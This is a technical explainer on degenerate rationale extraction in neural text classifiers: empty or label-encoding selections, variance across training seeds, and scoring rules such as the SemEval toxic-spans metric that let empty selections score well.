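# Degenerate rationale extraction: empty or uninformative selections that still score well on human agreement

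## What a rationale extractor is and how its selections are scored

A rationale extractor is the part of a text classifier that selects a subset of the words in an input. A second part, the predictor, then predicts the label from those words alone. Researchers call the selected words the rationale, and users see them as the explanation of the prediction. A user who wonders why a model marked a film review as negative, for example, can look at the few words the predictor used.

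Rationale extraction is an alternative to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method estimates which words mattered to a classifier that had the whole text. Such estimates can be wrong. An extractor removes this guesswork because the predictor receives only the words in the rationale. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design, which is still in use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) builds it from BERT, a pretrained language model, and also from vision transformers, where the extractor selects patches of an image instead of words.

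### The two-part model

The model's task is to predict a rating $y$ from a review of $l$ words. The extractor, which Lei and colleagues call the generator, processes the whole review in both directions and computes a selection probability for each word. It then uses these probabilities to draw a mask $z$, a string of zeros and ones in which a one means the word is kept. In the simpler of their two versions, each word's draw is independent of the others, given the text. In the other, an extra recurrent layer makes each draw depend on the earlier ones, so the extractor can favour whole phrases. The predictor, which they call the encoder, receives the kept words and outputs a rating. The prediction loss is the squared difference between this rating and the true one.

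Nobody shows the model which words a person would have chosen. The label is the only teaching signal, and on its own it would not produce an explanation at all: as Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out, nothing in the prediction loss stops the extractor from keeping the entire text, which turns the pair back into an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues therefore added two penalties, one on length and one on fragmentation. Joint training minimises

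$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{gen}(x)}\Big[\, \|\mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\|z\| \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}| \,\Big]$$

over the parameters of both networks at once. Here $\mathrm{gen}(x)$ is the extractor's distribution over masks, $\mathrm{enc}(z,x)$ is the predictor's output on the masked text, $\|z\|$ counts the selected words, and the last sum counts the switches between selected and unselected words. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are set by hand.

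In the beer-review experiments, Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice that. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.0003, the penalty is 0.0072 for a single run of twenty words in the middle of a review and 0.030 for twenty scattered words. Their best full-text network had a mean squared error of 0.0087. The penalty for an ordinary rationale is therefore of the same order as the prediction error, and a modest change in the weights can alter what the extractor does.

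Later versions often replace the plain word count with a target. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) penalises the distance between the selected share of the text and a preset level such as 10% or 20%, and Dai and Goebel penalise the squared distance from a target length, because the plain count makes length hard to control. As a side effect, a target also penalises selections that are too short, whereas a plain count is lowest when the mask is empty.

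### Why the mask is hard to train

Training the extractor by gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the extractor's parameters. With a mask of zeros and ones, this derivative is zero almost everywhere and therefore unusable, because a slight change in the extractor's scores nearly always leaves the mask unchanged and only occasionally flips a word. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would solve this in principle, but a text of $l$ words has $2^l$ masks, which is about $4\times10^{43}$ for a 145-word beer review.

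Lei and colleagues sample instead. Their method belongs to the REINFORCE family of estimators and rests on the identity

$$\nabla_{\theta_g}\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(z)\,\nabla_{\theta_g}\log p(z\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $c(z)$ is the full cost of a mask, penalties included, and $\theta_g$ stands for the extractor's parameters. The right-hand side needs no derivative of the mask. One draws a few masks, runs the predictor on each, and shifts the extractor's probabilities away from the expensive masks and towards the cheap ones. The estimate is unbiased but noisy.

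The alternative is to relax the mask. Bastings and colleagues draw each mask value from a distribution they call HardKuma, which covers 0 to 1 but gives nonzero probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1. Its samples vary smoothly with the extractor's parameters almost everywhere. Dai and Goebel use another common method, the straight-through estimator, which rounds soft scores to a hard mask in the forward pass and ignores the rounding in the backward pass. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), which applies masks to a network's internal states, relaxation worked much better than score-based sampling.

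Both kinds of extractor are hard to train. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, describe them as brittle, sensitive to their settings and prone to vary widely between runs. Training also involves what Dai and Goebel call a "chicken and egg" problem. The extractor relies on the predictor to learn which words matter, but the predictor can learn only from the words the extractor selects. Selections made before either network has learned anything can therefore influence the final state of both.

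### The beer reviews

Most of the evidence on extractors comes from one collection of beer reviews. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, gathered 1,586,259 reviews from BeerAdvocate, whose users rate each beer on appearance, smell, taste, feel (or palate) and overall impression, and describe it in free text. A reviewer may love a beer's colour and hate its taste. This makes the data useful for testing explanations, because a model that predicts the appearance rating ought to select the words about appearance.

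Checking this requires human labels. McAuley and colleagues had all 9,245 sentences in 1,000 reviews labelled by aspect. They first used workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, but the workers' labels matched the researchers' own only about 30% of the time, a kappa of 0.11. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. These two labelled the same reviews independently and reached a kappa of 0.93.

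Lei and colleagues turned this into the standard test for extractors. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The average correlation between two aspects' ratings is 63.5%, so a model could predict the appearance score quite well from the sentence about smell. To reduce this problem, they fitted a simple regression for each aspect on the other four ratings and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They trained on three aspects and scored the selections on the 994 annotated reviews. Of the words their better extractor chose for appearance, 96.3% were in sentences about appearance; the figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A baseline that took the words with the highest attention weights reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%.

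These numbers are impressive, and the beer data were still the main benchmark for Liu and colleagues in 2025. But the annotators marked sentences by topic. Every word in a sentence about appearance is a correct choice, so in "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" the article "a" counts as much as "pleasant". Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, add that each aspect is often covered by a single sentence, so an extractor can find the right sentence from its subject matter alone. High precision on this test shows that the extractor selected text about the right aspect, but not whether it picked out the opinion.

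### Plausibility, faithfulness and their scores

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the prediction is right. To illustrate the danger, it describes a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. Human highlights cannot expose this problem, because people who need an explanation don't already know what the model relied on and can only mark what they would have relied on themselves.

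ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, supplies the usual scores for both properties. For plausibility, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measure agreement with the highlighted words, most simply by token F1:

$$P=\frac{|\text{selected}\cap\text{highlighted}|}{|\text{selected}|},\qquad R=\frac{|\text{selected}\cap\text{highlighted}|}{|\text{highlighted}|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

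An invented ten-word review reads "gorgeous amber colour with thick foam but it tastes sour". The task is to decide whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance, and the human highlight covers the first six words. If the extractor selects "gorgeous", "thick", "foam" and "sour", three of its four words fall inside the highlight, so precision is 0.75. Those three words are half of the highlight, so recall is 0.5 and token F1 is 0.6.

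A stricter score compares spans, which are unbroken stretches of words. It divides the number of words two spans share by the number that either covers (intersection over union, or IOU), counts a selected span as a match if the result exceeds 0.5, and computes an F1 score from the matches. In the example, the best selected span, "thick foam", shares two words with a six-word highlight, so its IOU is 0.33. No span matches, and the selection that scored 0.6 earlier gets an IOU F1 of zero. For models that give each word a continuous importance score instead of a yes or no, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This means lowering the selection cut-off step by step, recording precision and recall at each step, and taking the area under the resulting curve.

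The scores for faithfulness rely on deletion. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class $j$ on the full text $x$, let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x\setminus r$ be the complement, the text with the rationale removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j,\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j.$$

A good rationale has a *low* sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score, so the names are a little misleading. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives the ten-word review a 0.90 probability of being positive about appearance, and gives the four selected words alone 0.80. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the rationale is nearly enough to produce the prediction by itself. If the remaining words, "amber colour with but it tastes", get 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, so removing the rationale removes much of the classifier's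 confidence.

When a model outputs continuous scores, there is no single rationale to delete. ERASER then either takes the top-scoring words, as many as human highlights contain on average in that dataset, or deletes in stages and averages the drop:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big(m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r_k)_j\big),$$

where $r_k$ holds the words up to stage $k$ and the stages cover the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Sufficiency has a matching version. DeYoung and colleagues call these the area over the perturbation curve.

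Sufficiency scores are harder to interpret in absolute terms than the formula suggests. Zero means that the rest of the text adds nothing, and a negative score means that the model was more confident without it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, computed the score for human highlights on six datasets with four language models. BERT's averages were positive across the tasks, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, had a negative average overall on the same texts and highlights. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mostly captures the effect of the omitted context and is informative only in relative terms. Cutting a text down to its highlights also often leaves an ungrammatical string unlike anything in the training data, which may affect the model's output as much as the missing evidence does.

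DeYoung and colleagues did not compute deletion scores for extractors that make a hard selection. They regard such models as "inherently faithful" because one knows exactly which words the predictor used, and they report only task performance and agreement with human highlights. In 2026, Dai and Goebel still described faithfulness as guaranteed by the design. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against this kind of exemption, arguing that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any other explanation. In the model above, the predictor sees only the rationale, but the extractor reads the whole text to choose it. An unselected word can therefore influence the prediction indirectly, by affecting which other words are selected.

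### Two ways to fail

Degenerate extraction takes two main forms, which work quite differently. In empty collapse, the extractor selects no words or almost none. Both of Lei and colleagues' penalties are zero for an empty mask, and the predictor gives every input the same answer, such as the average rating or the most common class. Selecting a run of $k$ words lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than $\lambda_1 k+2\lambda_2$. Early in training, before the predictor can use any word, selecting words barely lowers the prediction loss but still adds to the penalties.

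Encoding leaves the rationale at a normal length. The extractor works out the label from the full text and signals it through which words it selects, regardless of what they mean. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration and mention punctuation and position as possible signals. Liu and colleagues give an example from the beer data, which they admit they picked for effect. The model correctly predicts a positive label for appearance, but the whole rationale is a full stop. If the extractor selects a full stop in positive reviews and avoids it in negative ones, the predictor can infer the label from that choice alone.

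Papers on extractors usually report accuracy, the share of words selected, and agreement with human highlights. Accuracy is high under encoding by design, and it can stay high after empty collapse too. If 95% of the texts belong to one class, a predictor with no input can be right 95% of the time. The share of words selected reveals a fully empty rationale, but a near-empty one can pass for a success because short rationales are the aim, and an encoded rationale has whatever length the penalty is set to produce. Liu and colleagues accept that accuracy is a poor guide and judge their models mainly by agreement. Agreement does catch some failures. In two of the ERASER experiments where DeYoung and colleagues noted that training had degenerated, token F1 was zero, although task performance was within one percentage point of the same model trained with human highlights.

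Agreement also has a gap, because a selection can score well without expressing any opinion. If the extractor selects "amber colour with" from the ten-word review, all three words lie inside the highlight, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and token F1 is 0.67. That beats the 0.6 for "gorgeous", "thick", "foam" and "sour", even though "amber colour with" expresses no opinion. Suppose the extractor also selects only "amber colour" from the negative review "dull amber colour with thin foam but it tastes great", for a token F1 of 0.5. A predictor trained alongside this extractor can then classify both reviews correctly by checking whether the selection contains "with".

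Sufficiency would not necessarily help either, because the result depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The jointly trained predictor has learned the code, so it might give the label a probability of 0.95 from "amber colour with" alone, and the rationale would look sufficient. An ordinary classifier, trained on complete reviews and separately from this extractor, would give the label a probability near 0.5 from the same three words.

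## Extractors that select nothing: the same model trained five times

A number called the seed determines a neural network's random starting values and the random draws made during training. The same extractor, trained twice on the same data with different seeds, can therefore make very different selections. In the SPECTRA experiments, Guerreiro and Martins trained seven extractors with five seeds each and published the mean, lowest and highest results. On the beer reviews, a well-regarded extractor selected nothing in at least one of its five runs.

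### Five runs on the beer reviews

Each model learned to predict the appearance rating, and the specified rationale length was 10%. All seven extractors used the same kind of recurrent network and the same pretrained word vectors but differed in how they turned word scores into a mask.

Three were versions of Lei and colleagues' model: the original, trained with REINFORCE; one that subtracts a running average of the cost to reduce noise; and one, called Gumbel, that relaxes the zero-or-one draws. All three tended to end up selecting the whole text or none of it, so Guerreiro and Martins imposed a length on them at test time. They tuned the fourth, HardKuma, carefully and let it determine the length of its selections. Two more used sparse attention, which can give words a weight of exactly zero. One of these, fusedmax, also uses a penalty that pulls the weights of neighbouring words together.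 The seventh was their own SPECTRA. The table gives the beer results for five of the seven, as means with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Extractor | Share of words selected | Token F1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardKuma | .08 (.00–.17) | .37 (.00–.90) | .019 (.016–.020) |
| Sparsemax attention | .11 (.09–.13) | .48 (.41–.55) | .019 (.016–.021) |
| Fusedmax attention | .26 (.03–.98) | .39 (.29–.53) | .018 (.017–.019) |
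| SPECTRA | at most .10 | .61 (.56–.68) | .017 (.016–.019) |
| Gumbel, one span of imposed length | .10 | .42 (.41–.42) | .043 (.040–.048) |

HardKuma's five runs differed widely, though its averages look unremarkable. On average, it selected 8% of the words, close to the specified length, and its error equalled the .019 of an ordinary network that read the whole review. But its lowest share of selected words was .00, which after rounding means less than one word in a 145-word review. Token F1 ranged from .00 for the run that selected almost nothing to .90 for one that nearly reproduced the human highlights, far above any other extractor in the comparison. The mean F1 was .37, so the other three runs must have averaged about .32.

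The empty run's error was at most .020, the highest of the five runs. On the original five-star scale, that is a typical error of 0.71 stars, against 0.63 for the best run. On this test set, giving every review nearly the same rating works almost as well as reading everything. Fusedmax's error also varied little with the amount of text kept. All five of its runs had errors between .017 and .019, though one kept 3% of the words and another kept 98%.

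Reporting only the best run would hide the failure too. Bastings and colleagues, who introduced HardKuma, reported that it selected 13% of the text for appearance and that 98.1% of the selected words were inside the human annotation. The .90 run suggests that such a result is possible, but a single figure doesn't show how often training reaches it. They chose their models by validation loss, which does little to rule out an empty run that predicts almost as well as a good one.

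Five runs are too few to estimate how common the failure is. Guerreiro and Martins attribute the empty rationales to "some random seeds" without giving a count. If exactly one run in five was empty, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to about 70%. They also report a mean score of .90 for HardKuma on news articles, which is outside the range of .87 to .88 they print for it. The beer figures have no such inconsistency.

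### How training ends at nothing or everything

In the simpler version of Lei and colleagues' model, where the draws are independent, one can write down the pressure on each word. Let $p_t$ be the probability of selecting word $t$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the expected prediction loss with the word kept, minus the expected loss with it dropped, so that a useful word has a negative $\Delta_t$. For a word with neighbours on both sides, differentiating the training loss gives

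$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_t}=\Delta_t+\lambda_1+2\lambda_2\,(1-p_{t-1}-p_{t+1}).$$

Training lowers $p_t$ whenever this sum is positive. With an untrained predictor, $\Delta_t$ is close to zero for every word, but the length penalty $\lambda_1$ applies in full. If all the probabilities start at 0.5, the last term is zero, and the length penalty makes them fall. Once they are below 0.5, the fragmentation penalty also lowers them, because a selected word among unselected neighbours creates two switches.

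The same formula explains the opposite outcome. Lei and colleagues' experiments set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$, and at that ratio the two penalties cancel when the neighbours' probabilities average 0.625. Above that average, dropping a word adds more to the fragmentation penalty than it removes from the length penalty, so the two together push towards keeping the whole text.

Only $\Delta_t$ can stop the extractor from drifting toward empty selections, and its training signal is noisy. REINFORCE uses only the total cost of a mask, which mixes the contribution of a useful word such as "gorgeous" with the effects of 144 other draws in a 145-word review, so isolating that contribution takes many samples. The length penalty acts in the same direction in every review, so its effect accumulates much faster.

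As the selections shrink, the predictor has less text to learn from, and its predictions drift towards the average rating. Once they settle there, they hardly change when "gorgeous" is selected, so $\Delta_t$ stays near zero. Masks that contain the word also become rare, so the extractor has few chances to learn that it is useful.

HardKuma reduces the noise but keeps some of the imbalance. For each word, the extractor outputs two numbers that set the shape of a distribution between 0 and 1. The method stretches this distribution to run from −0.1 to 1.1, draws a value, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With both shape numbers at 0.5, a word gets exactly 0 about 16% of the time and exactly 1 about 21% of the time. Bastings and colleagues have a formula for the probability of an exact zero, so they can compute the gradient of the length penalty without sampling. The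 gradient of the prediction loss still depends on the draw, and it is zero whenever the value is exactly 0, because a slight change in the shape numbers doesn't change that value. A word whose value is almost always 0 therefore gets almost no signal from the prediction loss but still gets one from the length penalty.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) report the same problem in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* and attribute it to strong penalties that overpower the weak REINFORCE signal. They found that raising the fragmentation penalty to encourage longer phrases quickly led the model to select all the words or none.

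### Imposing a length at test time

A common fix is to change the selection after training. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found that Lei and colleagues' extractor and HardKuma both tended to select the whole text or nothing. They ran 20 trials of Lei and colleagues' extractor with different penalty weights, and in many of them the selection never settled at the desired length. To compare these models with their own, they fixed a length $k$ for each dataset and, at test time, selected either the $k$ highest-scoring words or the continuous span of $k$ words with the highest total score. Guerreiro and Martins adopted the same procedure for the three versions of Lei and colleagues' model.

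The procedure still produces a rationale from a collapsed extractor because even tiny scores can be ranked. Take the ten-word review "gorgeous amber colour with thick foam but it tastes sour", and suppose the extractor gives "gorgeous" a probability of .03, "thick" and "it" .02 each, and every other word .01. It selects nothing at a cut-off of 0.5, but with a quota of three words it selects "gorgeous", "thick" and "it", for a token F1 of .44. A results table then shows a rationale of normal length with moderate human agreement, and a reader cannot tell that the trained model had stopped selecting words.

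The Gumbel results on beer may be an example. With an imposed span, token F1 was between .41 and .42 in all five runs, which looks more reliable than HardKuma, but the mean error was .043, more than twice that of the empty HardKuma run. The predictor may have trained on whole or empty texts and received 10% selections only at test time, which could explain the higher error. The agreement score may have little to do with learning either. The best runs of the two REINFORCE versions also reached .42 with a single span. In the three beer reviews that Guerreiro and Martins print, the description of appearance comes at or near the start, so a span that fell there by default would score fairly well. They did not test this explanation.

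*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) provides a clearer case. Its extractors select whole sentences, and it reports the length of their selections before and after the repair. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the target was 20% of the sentences. An extractor with a length penalty kept only 4% in its own sampled masks, while one trained with the paper's method kept 22%. For the main results, the paper gave both the same 20% quota, and their task scores were 63.7 and 65.2, so the two models look similar from those results alone.

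Equalising selection lengths makes sense because longer selections tend to give better predictions, which can make comparisons misleading, and because an extractor may rank words well even if its cut-off is badly placed. But equalising can also be unfair to a working model. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma did poorly with imposed lengths and well with its own selection rule. Reporting the original selection length for every seed would preserve the comparison and reveal any collapse.

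A wide spread between seeds can still be a warning sign. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences with two balanced classes, Jain and colleagues report a mean F1 of .71 for Lei and colleagues' model with an imposed span, but the runs ranged from .49, about chance, to .83. For HardKuma on news articles, they report .77 with a range of .18 to .78. Five runs with those extremes could average at most .66, so the .77 is either a different kind of average or an error.

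### Length targets, priors and budgets

Other remedies act during training. Jain and colleagues changed the length penalty so that it applies only above a preset share of the text. Below that share, shortening the rationale no longer reduces the length penalty, but the fragmentation penalty is still lowest for an empty or complete mask, and their extractors collapsed anyway. A penalty on the distance from a target length, which *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still uses, does penalize selections that are too short. For Dai and Goebel's 256-token film reviews, a squared distance and a 10% target give an empty mask a penalty of $25.6^2$, or about 655, before weighting. Collapse is therefore penalized in each review, though the outcome still depends on the weight.

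Dai and Goebel also take more care than most over seeds and stopping. They repeated every experiment with ten seeds and saved the version of the model with the lowest development loss, including the length term. Using this loss to choose the model matters because Guerreiro and Martins found that early stopping by predictive performance often favoured HardKuma models that selected almost all of the text. Averages over ten seeds can still hide a failed run, so the ranges are still worth reporting.

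Bastings and colleagues use a Lagrangian target, which adjusts the penalty weight automatically. With $R$ for the expected share of selected words and $r$ for the target, training solves

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\phi,\theta}\;\; \text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,(R(\phi)-r),$$

where $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the extractor and the predictor. The weight $\lambda$ rises while selections are too long and falls while they are too short. If training converges, the *expected* share meets the target. Individual reviews can deviate from it, and convergence is uncertain, as the beer runs between 0 and 17% show. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same device on Lei and colleagues' model, training became unstable and sometimes ended with all words selected.

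A model can meet its target for the expected share of selected words and still produce an empty rationale. If every word has a 10% chance of a nonzero mask value, the expected share is 10%. But at test time HardKuma gives each word its most likely outcome, which is zero for all of them. It is unknown whether the empty beer run arose this way.

The sparse prior of Paranjape and colleagues replaces the count with a preferred probability $\pi$ for each sentence. The penalty for a sentence with selection probability $p$ is

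$$p\log\frac{p}{\pi}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\pi},$$

times a weight. It is zero at $p=\pi$. For $\pi=0.2$ it rises to 0.22 at $p=0$ and 1.61 at $p=1$, so it discourages both kinds of collapse. On five datasets the attained lengths were within two percentage points of the target, whereas the one-sided length penalty undershot on all five. But an extractor that gives every sentence a probability of 0.2, whatever it says, satisfies the prior perfectly. Only the prediction loss favours sentences with evidence.

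SPECTRA enforces a hard budget during selection. It scores whole masks, with a bonus for adjacent words, and searches for the best one within the budget. A smoothed version of this search gives exact gradients without random draws, which probably explains much of the stability in the table. Because the budget is only a maximum, it prevents the model from selecting the whole text but not, in principle, from selecting nothing. SPECTRA did not always score best, and on hotel reviews its token F1 was .37, against .52 for HardKuma.

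A top-$K$ rule always selects $K$ pieces of the input, but those pieces may be uninformative. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) applies such a rule to images of pathology slides and still needs a small penalty to steady the scores around the cut-off. Choosing well can be difficult even when the extractor doesn't collapse. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) points out that the many layers of a pretrained model blend information between words until relevant and irrelevant ones look alike, so it removes words in stages and controls the length at each stage.

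Predictive performance is a poor measure of how well an extractor uses its word budget. With one seed, Guerreiro and Martins varied SPECTRA's budget on IMDB film reviews and obtained an F1 of .891 with both 2% and 20% of the words. At 20%, most of the selected words may have contributed nothing to the score.

### Training the parts separately

FRESH, a method by Jain and colleagues, avoids joint training. It first trains a classifier on complete texts and scores each word's importance from the classifier's attention weights or gradients. It then cuts each text down to the top-scoring words or span and trains a new predictor on these extracts alone. Since no length penalty shortens the selections while the predictor is still learning, the feedback that leads to empty selections cannot start. The final predictor also trains on the kind of selection it will receive at test time.

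On the film-review sentences, FRESH with attention scores had a mean F1 of .81, ranging only from .80 to .82. Separate training does not remove all variation, though. On Evidence Inference, a set of medical abstracts, using attention scores to select a single span gave results from .59 to .73. The method also doesn't guarantee that the extracts contain the evidence the first classifier used. Because that classifier has read the whole text, which words it selects could itself reveal the label.

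Brinner and Zarrieß keep a single model but train its classification part only on unaltered text. They train the mask so that the selected words support the right label and the remaining words do not. An empty mask meets neither condition, because it leaves all the evidence in the remaining words. The classifier cannot drift towards an average answer, because it always has the full text. However, the prediction no longer depends on the rationale alone, so the rationale's faithfulness needs separate testing.

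### Whether short rationales help people

Pushing extractors towards short selections would be easier to justify if those selections helped readers. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 100 film reviews that the study's model had classified correctly. The researchers built an extractor with a controllable length and produced rationales of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each review, along with random selections of the same lengths. Crowd workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice, so nobody could piece the text together.

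At 10%, people guessed correctly 61% of the time from the extractor's words and 63% from the random ones. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference at this length, but their test compares which labels people chose, not how often they were right. The two-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the rationales were worse than random, though it does suggest they were no better. At 40%, the extractor had a clear advantage, with an F1 of .80 for negative reviews against .70 for random words. Gains levelled off around that length, well above the 10 to 30% that many extractors aim for. The study covers one dataset and one extractor, so 40% is not a general recommendation.

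Random text is a strong baseline for longer selections too. In a similar test by Jain and colleagues, with a quota of 30%, people identified the sentiment of a film review 84% of the time from a random unbroken span, 92% from FRESH's spans, and 88% from spans chosen by Lei and colleagues' model. On MultiRC, where people judged whether an answer to a question about a passage was correct, they were 57% accurate with spans from Lei and colleagues' model and 65% accurate with random spans.

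## Toxic comments: scoring rules that reward an empty selection

The extractor that selected nothing on the beer reviews had a token F1 of zero, so the agreement score exposed the failure. This works only if people have highlighted something in each text. In some datasets, many texts have no highlight. If the extractor also selects nothing in such a text, precision and recall are both zero divided by zero, so the designers of the score have to choose a value. A common choice is 1, the maximum.

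SemEval-2021 Task 5, a public competition to find the toxic parts of online comments, scored every team with this rule. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) report in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* that 91 teams submitted valid predictions for its 2,000 test posts. Most teams trained their systems directly on human highlights. A few trained only a toxicity classifier, estimated how much each word affected its output, and kept the words above a threshold.

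### How a toxic post ends up without a highlight

The comments came from the Civil Comments platform. At least three raters had already judged each comment, and a majority had found it toxic. New raters then highlighted the words responsible. They were asked to highlight nothing and tick a box instead if the comment was not toxic or if the whole comment deserved highlighting. An empty annotation could therefore mean either that none of the comment was toxic or that all of it was.

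The organisers then combined the raters' highlights by majority vote on each character. If three raters each mark a different insult, no character gets a majority and the post gets no highlight. One test post without a highlight reads "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove," though most readers would probably mark something in it.

Such posts made up 19.7% of the test set but only 6.1% of the training set (Luu and Nguyen, 2021, *UIT-ISE-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*). Few of the test posts were harmless, though. Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2021), in *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, looked up the original toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, and found that only 17 of the 2,000 test posts scored below 0.75.

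### What an always-empty system would score

The competition computed F1 on characters instead of words, separately for each post, and averaged the results. With $S$ for the selected characters and $G$ for the highlighted ones, the score for a post is

$$F_1^{+}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ and } G \text{ are both empty}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if exactly one of them is empty}\\[2pt] \text{the usual } F_1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

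and zero if the two sets don't overlap. There is a case for the first line. A system that correctly finds nothing to mark has done its job, and one that marks harmless words has not. But the rule makes each post without a highlight an all-or-nothing item, worth as much as a perfect selection elsewhere.

Let $e$ be the share of posts without a highlight, $a$ the fraction of those posts that a system leaves empty, and $F$ its mean score on the highlighted posts. Its overall score is then

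$$e\,a+(1-e)\,F.$$

A system that always returns nothing has $a=1$ and $F=0$, so it scores $e$. On the competition's test set, that is about 19.7 out of 100, calculated from the share of unhighlighted posts rather than taken from a submission. The organisers' random baseline, which marked each character with a probability of one half, scored 12.22. It almost never left a post empty, so its score came from the highlighted posts, where it must have averaged about 15. The always-empty system would score zero on those posts but more than seven points higher overall.

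Both figures are well below the median score of 67.58 and the best score of 70.83, so nobody could have done well in this competition by selecting nothing.

### Most systems marked too much

The competing systems mostly made the opposite mistake. Pavlopoulos and colleagues note that many seemed strongly biased toward marking something in every post, and that many teams reported very poor results on posts without highlights. Training on data in which 94% of posts have a highlight does little to teach a system to leave a post unmarked.

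Paraschiv and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how many points their submitted system lost by marking text in posts with no human highlight. It scored 65.73 overall and marked something in 295 such test posts. If 19.7% of the 2,000 test posts (394) had no highlight, the system correctly left only about a quarter of them unmarked, and its mean score on the highlighted posts would be about 76. If it had made the same selections in the highlighted posts and marked nothing in the others, it would have scored about 80, well above the winner. But some of the penalty is undeserved, since in many of the 295 posts the system marked words such as "stupid" and "crap", which raters had usually highlighted in the training data.

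Luu and Nguyen tried to fix the problem by adding a separate classifier to filter out non-toxic posts, for which the system then returned an empty selection. The score rose only from 61.32 to 62.23. They attribute the small gain to the limited number of unhighlighted posts. Another possible reason is that nearly all the test posts were toxic, judging by the toxicity scores, so the filter had little to remove.

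### How abstaining can hide a poor extractor

The rule can also let a partly collapsed extractor score almost as well as a working one. In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, 20 have no highlights. Extractor A always selects something, so it gets zero on those 20. It averages an F1 of .6 on the other 80, which makes its overall score .48. Extractor B selects nothing on the 20 unhighlighted posts and on 40 of the highlighted ones, and averages .6 on the remaining 40. It gets 20 points for the first group, none for the second and 24 for the third, which makes its overall score .44.

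On highlighted posts alone, A scores .60 and B scores .30. B selects nothing in half of the posts where people highlighted something, yet its official score is only .04 lower than A's.

The ranking depends on $e$, the share of posts with no highlight. If B still abstains on all of those posts and on half of the rest, it overtakes A when $e+.3(1-e)$ exceeds $.6(1-e)$, which happens when $e$ is above about 23%. The share in the competition's test set was just below this. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, kept the scoring rule for a larger dataset, although the share there was well above 23%, with no highlight in about 5,000 of 11,000 posts. An always-empty system would score roughly 45 on that dataset. Because 5,000 is a rounded count, the exact score could be anywhere from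 41 to 50.

Their comparison includes a random baseline, which scored 7.3, but not an empty one. A lookup method that marks every word found inside a training highlight scored 41.0, no better than selecting nothing. Selections based on BERT's attention weights scored 49.1, which may or may not be better than selecting nothing. The same technique with an older recurrent network scored 57.7, and the best system, trained on human highlights, scored 63.0. The paper calls the attention-based selections surprisingly promising, but only the recurrent network's score clearly supports this.

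In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) report a case where selecting less raised the score. They tested eleven methods on the competition's toxic posts and on extra, non-toxic comments, for which the correct selection is empty. They scored the two groups separately and combined the scores with a harmonic mean. One method built a list of toxic words from HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, and marked those words in the competition's posts. A threshold set how often a word had to appear inside highlights to be listed.

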